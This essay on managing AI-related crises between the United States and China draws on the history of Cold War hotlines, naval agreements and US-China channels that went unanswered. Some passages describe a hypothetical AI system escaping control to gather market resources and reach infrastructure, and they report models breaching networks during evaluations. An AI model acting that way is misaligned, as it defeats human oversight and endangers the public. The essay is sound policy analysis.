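# Crisis management between great powers over advanced AI, and when to build it

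## What would an AI crisis between great powers be, and what tools exist to manage one?

Crisis management between great powers means keeping an accident, a misreading or a small clash between rival states from growing into a war. Most of its tools are modest, such as direct lines between capitals, promises to warn each other of certain events, rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close quarters, and regular meetings of officials to review what went wrong. The best-known example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963. Advanced AI has added new kinds of accidents and misreadings. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

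### Terms and tasks

A great power is a state whose choices other leading states must take into account in any major crisis. In advanced AI, the great powers are chiefly the United States and China, which lead in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders believe they face a high risk of war or grave loss and have little time to decide. A dispute over chip exports can go on for years and do lasting harm, but it is not a crisis unless it forces leaders to decide quickly.

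An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, acts unexpectedly, or is stolen or misused, causing or threatening serious harm. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS, uses a somewhat stricter definition, under which the event must endanger life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance decays over months.

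Most incidents never come near a crisis. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson models how one might become a crisis. The paper grew out of a Track II dialogue (talks between unofficial experts from rival countries) that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University convene. Sisson divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases. In the initiation phase, a system fails, or a government decides to use it in a provocative or dangerous way. The action phase is whatever the drone or software then does, and the effect phase is the resulting deaths or damage to equipment or infrastructure. In the response phase, the harmed state may limit the damage at home, engage the military it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it responds with AI-enabled weapons of its own, those can fail or provoke in turn, and the sequence starts again. The model covers only military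 platforms, but its last phase applies to civilian incidents too, since they also turn into confrontations once a government has decided who was responsible and what to do to them.

A crisis mechanism can perform four tasks, and one that does a single task well may not do the others at all. Notification means promptly telling another government that an event has happened or is about to happen. Answering questions is harder, because the reply has to come from someone who knows the system and whom the other side has some reason to believe. In consultation, governments discuss what an event means and what each will do about it. In a review afterwards, officials reconstruct the event and fix their procedures. If an American naval drone strayed toward a Chinese destroyer, for example, the United States would notify China that it had lost control of the drone, answer when Beijing asked whether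 the drone was armed, consult on whether the destroyer may shoot it down, and review the case with China a month later.

A hotline, a standing direct link between governments for use in a crisis, can carry the first three of these conversations if the governments have decided beforehand who will answer and what they may say. Current proposals for AI differ in scope. Elmgren and Koh, writing before the September agreement, would limit a channel to factual, technical information and exclude attribution, so it would be used for notifying and answering. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would also handle consultation and review after an incident, and would develop shared definitions and exchange information when there is no crisis.

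Confidence-building measures are used earlier, to make a state's conduct easier to read without limiting its forces or capabilities. Colin Kahl, in a reply to Sisson, suggests several for military AI: notice of exercises that involve drone swarms, a shared catalogue of the ways systems fail, an exchange of testing principles (though not of code), and agreed protocols for checking that a voice or text on an official line is genuine. The last is needed because AI can fake both, and a call may do more harm than no call if either side suspects that the voice on the line is synthetic.

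### Five routes from AI to a crisis

The clearest case is a military system malfunctioning near a rival's forces. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) describes a scenario in which one of the thousands of autonomous systems the United States intends to deploy loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want the Chinese military to know that nobody intended what the system was doing. Sisson lists three possible causes: an error that engineers can find, an error in a model that nobody can interpret, or a signal distorted by natural interference. An officer might also have acted without authority. The captain of a Chinese ship would see the drone approaching without knowing the cause or whether anyone intended it.

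A cyberattack can set two governments against each other even when neither launched it. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to attack American power companies, routing its traffic through rented servers in China. Two states lose power, investigators trace the intrusion to Chinese addresses, and the president faces calls to retaliate before anyone has established who ran the agent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will make confident attribution impossible, partly because an attacker could use it to generate disinformation about who was responsible. It also warns that AI-enabled operations below the threshold of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. That escalation is a forecast, but the capability behind it exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero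 Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a well-defended simulated network without human help in every completed run. Ordinary attackers are some way behind this. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the weaknesses under attack are familiar ones.

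Theft of a model could also cause a crisis. A model's weights are the numbers that training has produced, and whoever holds them can run the model. A criminal ring might copy the weights of an American frontier model, strip out the safeguards and sell the result. If banks in Shanghai were attacked a few weeks later with software that Chinese analysts recognised as American, Beijing would have to judge whether criminals were responsible or Washington was using the theft as cover. As Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a thief can take a model that its developer uses only internally, so China might not have known that the model existed. The two governments at least want the same thing here. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries worry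 about such capabilities reaching non-state actors, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. In Ruhl's second scenario, China learns that the leading AI lab of a third country has trained a very capable system, which has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and to seek access to systems linked with critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act. They start out on the same side, but each could mistake the system for the other's work, or one could try to shut it down while the other is still trying to trace it. Nothing on this scale has happened, though in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, as Martin (2026) reported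 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

A crisis can also begin without an incident, when one state suspects that a rival is close to a decisive lead and considers sabotage or force while it still can. For example, it might receive an intelligence report that a data centre abroad has started to train a system that will put its owner out of reach within months. The report may be wrong, and there may be no time to check it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines a deterrence scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would derail each other's bids for superintelligence by covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical strikes. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the paper argues, the scheme would depend on missiles alone, and a state that fired them at a data centre would risk nuclear escalation. Such a confrontation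 would also add to existing ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war.

Why would waiting look so dangerous? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal answer by setting a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, beside a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state considers a first strike that succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If the strike fails, the state suffers destruction D, and mounting it costs I either way. A state that waits survives, and the model scores that as zero. Striking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, which means that the prize must exceed

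$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With I at 1, D at 100 and an even chance of success, V must exceed 102. If the other side hides its missiles well enough to cut the chance of success to one in ten, V must exceed 910. The case for waiting gets stronger as the war would be worse and retaliation more certain.

In the paper's model of the AI race, a state that holds back does nothing to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. Even a very large expected disaster therefore gives it no reason to hold back. The model is about deploying AI, but it describes how a government might be thinking when it considers bombing a data centre. The result assumes that the rival will press on regardless and that nobody can punish the state that goes first. Threats of sabotage are an attempt to change the second assumption. Consultation might change the first if it gave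 each government reliable knowledge of what the other was building, which a hotline alone would not do.

### How an AI crisis would differ from a nuclear one

Governments own nuclear weapons, so their own officers are the first to know when one goes missing. AI, as Edelman puts it, is a private-sector invention over which no state has a monopoly. A company's engineers will be the first to learn of a theft or of a model behaving strangely, and someone will then have to report it up to the government. Nationalising AI development would shorten this chain of reporting but not remove it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers a single AGI project under US government control, still expects technical teams to learn of a danger before the leadership does.

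Legislators have started to give companies deadlines, measured in days, for reporting serious AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act allows about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The runaway system Ruhl describes would leave only minutes to respond, so a company could meet these deadlines and still report too late for its government to warn a rival.

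Attribution is slow as well. Satellites can trace a ballistic missile to its launch site within minutes, but tying a cyberattack to a government can take weeks and may yield only a probable answer. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) identify three difficulties in containing a loss of control during a conflict: noticing it, working out where it came from, and intervening. They call this part of their analysis speculative and acknowledge that AI-enabled monitoring may make a loss of control easier to notice.

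AI models can also spread quickly once stolen. A thief can copy a model to a thousand machines before its owner has confirmed the theft, whereas a stolen warhead remains a single object that a search party can in principle recover. Early warning is therefore more useful than it would be for a lost bomb, and late warning much less useful. Leaders may also have less time to decide. During the Cold War, no smaller conflict grew into a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked and that depended partly on direct communication and on having hours to decide, and they expect AI to reduce that time.

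The hardest difference to deal with may be that accidents and attacks look alike. Nuclear forces have also had false alarms, but the owner of a missile could usually find out whether it had launched, whereas the owner of an AI system may not know why it acted as it did. In Sisson's model, other states see only the action, which looks the same whether a fault or an order caused it. If engineers cannot identify the fault, the government has no good answer to give when another state calls. Sun Chenghao, another respondent to Sisson, wants crisis lines to include technical means of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act. That would be valuable but very hard to do, because an attacker would also report a malfunction, and militaries are very reluctant to share the logs that might disprove it.

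### Preventing crises, managing them and limiting AI

Sisson separates measures that make a crisis less likely, which she calls governance, from measures that reduce its consequences, which she calls preparedness. One of Kahl's suggestions, a pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet, is preventive. A phone line mostly helps manage a crisis that has already begun. Ruhl treats the two kinds of measure as layers of one defence, with the second needed if the first fails. Limits on AI development, such as a cap on the size of training runs, restrict the technology itself. Navies would still have their existing drones, which could stray, even if everyone obeyed such a cap, and an excellent hotline would not slow the race for better models.

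These aims also require different things of governments. Limits need verification, which Kahl explains is difficult for AI. Software with military uses is likely to be on both civilian and military networks, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite runs AI. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose weaknesses and look like espionage. The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose avoids these problems because it is voluntary, carries no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage. These features make it easier to agree on, but they also allow a government to take part in good faith without limiting what it builds.

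The aims sometimes conflict. *Against racing to AGI* holds that mutual deterrence would slow AI development on both sides, which is what advocates of limits want. But deterrence would do this by keeping each government ready to attack the other's AI projects, which would give each good reason to interpret a power failure at one of its own data centres as the start of an attack.

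## How well did the Cold War hotline, naval agreement and notification centres work?

Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders, wrote a code of conduct for their navies, signed two agreements on nuclear accidents and crises, and planned two notification centres that would exchange notices around the clock. The evidence on the hotline is the most mixed. The naval agreement and the notification centres dealt with smaller matters and probably did more to reduce everyday friction, although nobody has measured how much.

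### The hotline

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev sent John Kennedy a letter sketching a settlement. A messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff had to translate, encipher and cable it. The White House received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy, according to the heading of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the State Department's text of the letter. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours.

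By the next morning Khrushchev had sent a second message demanding more, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two to believe. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. On 28 October Khrushchev accepted terms over the radio. Kennedy answered at once, explaining in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that the official text had not yet reached him.

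The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. It was a teletype link, not the red telephone shown in films. American officials had at first considered a telephone, but Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that a call seemed likely to make matters worse through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation, whereas a written message gave a leader time to think before replying. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so translators on the receiving side worked from the sender's exact words.

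The memorandum and its annex set out the link's route and equipment in detail. The main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each country supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters, a year's spare parts and tools. Each also made the cipher tapes for the messages it would send, and handed them to the other's embassy in its own capital. The cipher machine was Norwegian, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2024), and it used one-time tapes, which combine a message with a random key that is used only once. Neither side therefore had to reveal to the other how it protected its own secrets.

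Operators tested the hotline every hour. Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers* describes American operators sending passages of Shakespeare or encyclopedia entries, and Soviet operators sending pages from a Russian dictionary or articles from *Pravda*. The tests mattered because the line was fragile. In 1965, for example, a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable.

The hotline's first serious use came almost four years after it opened. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived at 7:59 on the morning of 5 June 1967, hours after Israel and its Arab neighbours had gone to war. The line carried twenty messages in six days. At its fastest, it worked as its designers had hoped. Notes in the US State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that on 10 June Moscow transmitted a message at 8:48, Washington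 received it at 8:52, a translator finished a version at 9:00 and President Johnson had it at 9:05. The process took seventeen minutes, compared with eleven and a half hours in 1962.

The best example of the hotline's use is Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked in the Mediterranean on 8 June. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for American intervention in the war. He used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and why the planes were in the air. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the room for many of these exchanges. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he calls the message a very successful use of the line and says it made a big impression on the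 Russians.

The hotline also helped in a less familiar case from the same week. Soviet newspapers had been reporting that American aircraft were taking part in the attack on Egypt, and American diplomats had complained to little effect. Johnson then complained over the hotline, adding that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. The Soviet government checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, found no evidence for the story, and dropped it from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson, and American officials kept rebutting the accusation after the Soviet government had privately abandoned it.

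The line also carried threats. On the morning of 10 June, with Israeli forces advancing into Syria, Kosygin warned that unless they stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take action, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included those two words. Richard Helms, the CIA director, remembered advisers speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson replied calmly, without a counter-threat, but ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed after six messages in just over three hours, partly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

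Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this moment. That seems to overstate the hotline's role, since Moscow could have delivered an ultimatum through its embassy. But that ultimatum would have arrived later, when the fighting might already have been over, and much of the threat's force came from its speed.

The hotline's speed caused another problem because the rest of each government could not keep up. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and before he did, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without any withdrawal. Thompson believed Washington would probably have agreed to the version Moscow preferred. Four days later a KGB officer arranged a lunch with an American official to find out how the United States would respond to Soviet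 intervention, but by the time they met the question no longer mattered. Simon and Simon conclude that the line was a poor channel for negotiation and that leaders who rely on it may act before slower sources have reported.

Written messages could also be misunderstood. American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address the premier and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so President Johnson's first message began that way. The Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

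Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, but historians have ready access only to the messages from 1967. Accounts of later messages are not always reassuring. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow that was meant, by Kissinger's own account, "to keep up the pressure". The official American history attached to the *Memorandum of Understanding* confirms only that the line was in use during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The Associated Press lists the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 among the crises that leaders discussed over the hotline, and Miller reports Jimmy Carter's claim that he used it to send Moscow the toughest message of his presidency. Such messages may have been useful, since a rival needs to know when it has crossed a line, but the hotline's founders did not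 have this use in mind.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 operated much further down the chain of command than the hotline. Through the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and trained their guns on each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A captain who wanted to show resolve could start a crisis without orders from Washington or Moscow.

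The American navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the naval agreement in Moscow. It requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it. Crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them, or shine searchlights onto their bridges. Pilots must approach ships with caution, and may not practise attacks on them or perform aerobatics over them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban to simulated attacks on civilian ships.

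The rules depend on signals. Sailors already had the International Code of Signals, which uses flags or lights to stand for set phrases, and the two navies added a table of signals for manoeuvres that the code did not cover well. An American carrier could signal to a Soviet destroyer that it was about to launch aircraft on a certain course, and the destroyer's captain could move aside without an interpreter. The navies also promised radio warnings of exercises that might endanger shipping or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead.

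After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in the two capitals. Once a year, delegations of naval officers met to review the year's incidents case by case, using logs and photographs. Officers rather than diplomats ran these meetings, and the navies kept them out of the news, so an officer could admit that a captain had behaved badly without making a public concession. The officers on the other side also knew from experience how hard it is to stop a large ship.

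Naval officers on both sides credited the agreement with a fall in dangerous encounters. An early test came in October 1973, when the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war. Soviet ships followed American carriers closely for weeks without a serious collision. Later, however, a submerged Soviet submarine ran into the carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan in 1984, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The Black Sea incident arose from a dispute between the governments over whether foreign warships had a right to pass through those waters, not from a misunderstanding between captains, and a code of conduct for seamanship could not settle it.

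The negotiators deliberately left a minimum distance between ships out of the naval agreement. The Soviet side wanted one, but a fixed distance would have been hard to measure at sea and easy to exploit, so the agreement relies on the judgement of the officers on the bridge.

### Duties to warn and consult

Two agreements from the same years concern nuclear weapons more directly. The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference with the systems themselves, in circumstances that could lead to war. It must give notice of planned missile launches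 that will go beyond its territory towards the other side. The agreement names the hotline as the main channel for urgent cases.

These duties are narrow enough for an official to know when one applies. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973, is much broader. If relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, or between either of them and another country, appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, the two must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert that risk.

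The June agreement was tested four months later. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American forces jointly enforce a ceasefire in Egypt, and warned that Moscow might otherwise consider acting alone. He sent the message through the Soviet ambassador. Nixon's advisers raised the alert level of American forces around the world before sending a reply, which cited the agreement as a reason for the Soviet Union not to act alone. The two capitals exchanged messages that night, which could be called consultation, but the duty to consult does not seem to have changed what either side did, and Washington used the text mainly as an argument.

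### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

By the 1980s several American analysts wanted to supplement the hotline with a joint crisis centre, where officers of both countries would sit together. In September 1987 the governments agreed to a more modest arrangement, a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and both opened the next spring. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Watch officers staff them day and night, and satellite circuits carry text and images between them. Miller describes the centres as an elaboration of the hotline that creates an institution at the working level of government. Their staffs communicate constantly, while a president may go years without a reason to use the hotline.

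Most messages from the notification centres are routine. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires at least 24 hours' notice of any strategic ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notice stays valid for four days, so a delay for bad weather does not require another message. Treaty notices also follow set templates with a place for each item, so a watch officer does not have to interpret their tone and can see at once if something is missing.

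Most of the centres' work came from arms control treaties. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years, for example when a missile or bomber moved from one base to another. Few of these concerned a crisis, but exchanging them kept the circuits working and the staff in practice. It also showed each side what normal activity looked like, which made anything unusual easier to notice.

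A notice can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In late 1994 Norway told neighbouring countries, including Russia, that it would soon launch a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew saw an unfamiliar rocket off the Norwegian coast, on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. Nobody had told them about the launch, and they treated it as a possible attack. The alarm went up the chain of command until it activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could have authorised a nuclear response. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

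Specialists disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took the alarm, though the lapse itself is not in doubt. Norway had properly warned Russia of the launch, but the warning stopped somewhere between a ministry in Moscow and a radar station near Murmansk. A better line between Oslo and Moscow would not have helped. The Russian government needed a rule about who had to be told before the launch, and a way to check that they had been. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers of both countries would watch early-warning data side by side, but it never opened.

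### How good is the evidence?

Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson told Kosygin that the hotline had helped to ease the situation. Simon and Simon, who examined each message, can only partly confirm this. They point out that neither side used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, while Egypt expelled United Nations troops and closed the Straits of Tiran. They also suspect that Moscow drafted Kosygin's first message before the fighting began, because it was vague and mentioned only Egypt and Israel when Jordan and Syria were already fighting too. On that reading, the message was meant to buy time. This is plausible, though they concede that Soviet leaders may simply have been behind on the news.

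Ruhl, who proposed the AI hotline discussed earlier, has also reviewed the general case for hotlines and finds their effectiveness highly uncertain. He classed about 86 per cent of the 1967 messages as attempts to manage the crisis, 5 per cent as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. However, one ultimatum can outweigh many polite messages. Miller sees the 1967 ultimatum as an escalation, while the Australian scholar Desmond Ball thought the exchange of grave warnings and reassurances may have prevented a clash.

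The hotline's effect is hard to judge, mainly because there is no way to know how the same crises would have gone without it. Governments tend to set up such lines when relations are improving, and better relations make crises easier to settle anyway. The same doubt applies to the 1972 naval agreement, which was signed as relations were generally improving. Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a full list of when it used the hotline, and the messages that officials choose to declassify may not be typical.

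Cases in which nobody used the hotline are just as hard to interpret. In November 1983 some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for an attack, and there is no known hotline message about it. American leaders did not realise at the time how worried Moscow was, so they had no reason to send reassurance, and the lack of a message may not mean that the line failed. In a reported success, Moscow used the line in December 1984 to warn that a stray missile was heading towards West Germany, but the story seems to rest on a British tabloid.

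History does not provide a comparison between crises with and without a working hotline, and Ruhl suggests experiments as a partial remedy. In a simulated nuclear crisis, some players would have a line to the other side and others would find that it had failed. Researchers would then compare how often each group escalated. Ruhl estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The results would be suggestive at best, because people in a game do not fear for their lives.

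Does this uncertainty mean that hotlines are not worth having? Ruhl offers a rough calculation about a line sturdy enough to survive the start of a nuclear war, when leaders might want to keep it limited. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, that one such war in five grows into a catastrophe that kills a billion people, and that a sturdy line would prevent one in a thousand of those escalations, cutting the probability from 20 to 19.98 per cent. The expected number of lives saved each year is then

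$$0.01 \times (0.2000 - 0.1998) \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

Ruhl's inputs are guesses, presented only as an illustration, but the calculation shows why a cheap line can be worth keeping even if it almost never makes a difference. If a line instead made escalation slightly more likely, by carrying threats faster or giving leaders false confidence, the same calculation would give 2,000 lives lost. The calculation may not apply to the existing hotline. Moscow and Washington have added satellites, fax and, in 2008, email, but Miller cites Ball's 1991 judgement that the line could not keep them connected throughout a nuclear exchange.

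Miller still calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having, which seems right given how little it costs. The evidence for its value is that communication was faster in 1967 than in 1962, along with a few messages such as the one about the *Liberty*. This evidence does not show that the hotline has prevented a war.

### The features that lasted

In 1984 Thomas Schelling, an economist who was among the first to propose a hotline, complained that it had not led to many further preparations for calming crises. The measures that did follow, and that officials kept using, were mostly modest. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington cut back many of its contacts with Moscow, but the two navies kept holding annual reviews of the naval agreement. Both sides still wanted to avoid collisions at sea, and meeting about them did not imply approval of anything else. In 2023 Russia suspended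 its participation in New START and stopped sending the notices that the treaty required, but said it would continue to announce missile launches under the narrower 1988 agreement, which had its own legal basis.

Routine use seems to matter as much as narrow scope. American and Russian officers who ran air operations over Syria had their own line, which they used as often as ten or twelve times a day in 2017, according to press reports that Miller cites. Calls that frequent are routine, so they don't signal alarm or weakness the way a leader's use of the hotline does. That difference helps explain why the hotline can go unused in the weeks when a question might still be easy to answer.

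The people at each end also did the same job. Naval officers could discuss a near-collision as a problem of seamanship, and the watch officers in the two centres handled the same kinds of notices every day. Fixed signals and templates meant they had to improvise less, but a template works only for events that somebody has foreseen. Johnson could not have learned what Kosygin meant to do about Syria from a table of flag signals or a missile launch notice, so the two men had to write to each other in their own words.

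## Why have crisis lines between Washington and Beijing gone unanswered?

In June 1967, Alexei Kosygin sometimes took hours to reply to Lyndon Johnson. American officials who call Beijing in a crisis have often waited much longer, and some never got an answer. In most of the known cases, Chinese leaders either had not yet decided what to say or had decided not to talk, and nobody blames the equipment. A line for AI incidents would depend on the same kind of decisions.

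### The channels

The two oldest channels date from 1998. In January the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but which gives neither side a way to call the other in an emergency. In April the two foreign ministers announced a secure telephone line between the presidents. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces that line to the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

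The militaries got their own line ten years later. American officials proposed one in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. The agreement followed a tense year in which China destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test and refused to let American warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. In 2014 the two sides agreed to notify each other of major military activities, and in 2015 they named the link as a way to do so and added video calls. A hotline for cybercrime followed in 2016.

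The Defense Telephone Link is far slower to use than the line between Washington and Moscow. Karson and Koh report that a call on it needs 48 hours' notice. That is workable when two defence ministers want to discuss a planned exercise, but too slow for a warning about a drone nearing a destroyer.

### Four tests

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. President Bill Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin. Jiang refused the call for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland, and suspended military contacts. By the time the two men spoke, on 14 May, Clinton had apologised in public and crowds in Beijing had thrown stones at the American embassy. The United States later paid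 $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and $28 million for the building. The Chinese government never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. An earlier call might not have changed that, but Jiang would have heard the explanation from Clinton before the protests had run for days.

Accounts disagree about communication between Washington and Beijing after a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. Karson and Koh write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland write instead that the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, called the Chinese foreign ministry, which took twelve hours to answer. A Taiwanese commentary, 愛傳媒's *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄*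 (2026), blames the lack of any mechanism for immediate communication. The two militaries had no such mechanism, but the presidents had had a line for three years.

The account in which Prueher made the call seems the most reliable, because it identifies the caller, the office he called and the delay. It also makes Hainan a weaker example of a failed hotline, since an ambassador was waiting for a ministry in the same city to call back. It is unclear whether anyone also tried the presidents' line. China held the crew for eleven days, until Prueher delivered a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. The aircraft was returned disassembled in July. In September, officers from both countries discussed the collision at a special meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement.

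In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded with live-fire exercises around the island. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. Beijing then cancelled calls between regional commanders, defence policy talks, and meetings under the maritime agreement, according to 愛傳媒. Karson and Koh point out that China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link but left it dormant, so American officials could not have told from the announcement whether anyone would answer a call on it.

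It is hard to say what a call would have achieved that week. Xi Jinping had warned Joe Biden about the visit by phone on 28 July, and each government knew what the other thought. American officials later compared the episode to watching two trains on course to collide, with each side convinced it was within its rights. The exercises wound down after about a week without settling the dispute, and military contacts began to resume only in late 2023.

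Military contacts might have resumed sooner without the dispute over a Chinese high-altitude balloon, which an American fighter shot down on 4 February 2023 after it had spent about a week over North America. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that the wind had carried off course. Austin asked for a call over the Defense Telephone Link, which American officials had understood to be for such incidents. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused, and his ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Diplomats stayed in contact. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken by phone to Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, the day before the shootdown, and met him in Munich two weeks later. Blinken went to Beijing in June, and in November Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts.

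Two less famous cases help to interpret these four. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Its crew acknowledged American radio requests to return the drone but then ignored them, and neither government seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link. China returned the drone a few days later. The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officers feared that President Donald Trump would start a military clash before the election. Unofficial Track II contacts had passed this worry on to the Pentagon, so Milley knew what to say when he used the link to assure his counterpart that no clash was coming.

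Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American side, which placed the calls. Calls that prevent a crisis may go unreported, so the record probably makes the lines look somewhat worse than they are. The record also groups together a president's refusal, a slow ministry and a dormant military link, which may have different causes.

### Waiting for a decision, or showing displeasure

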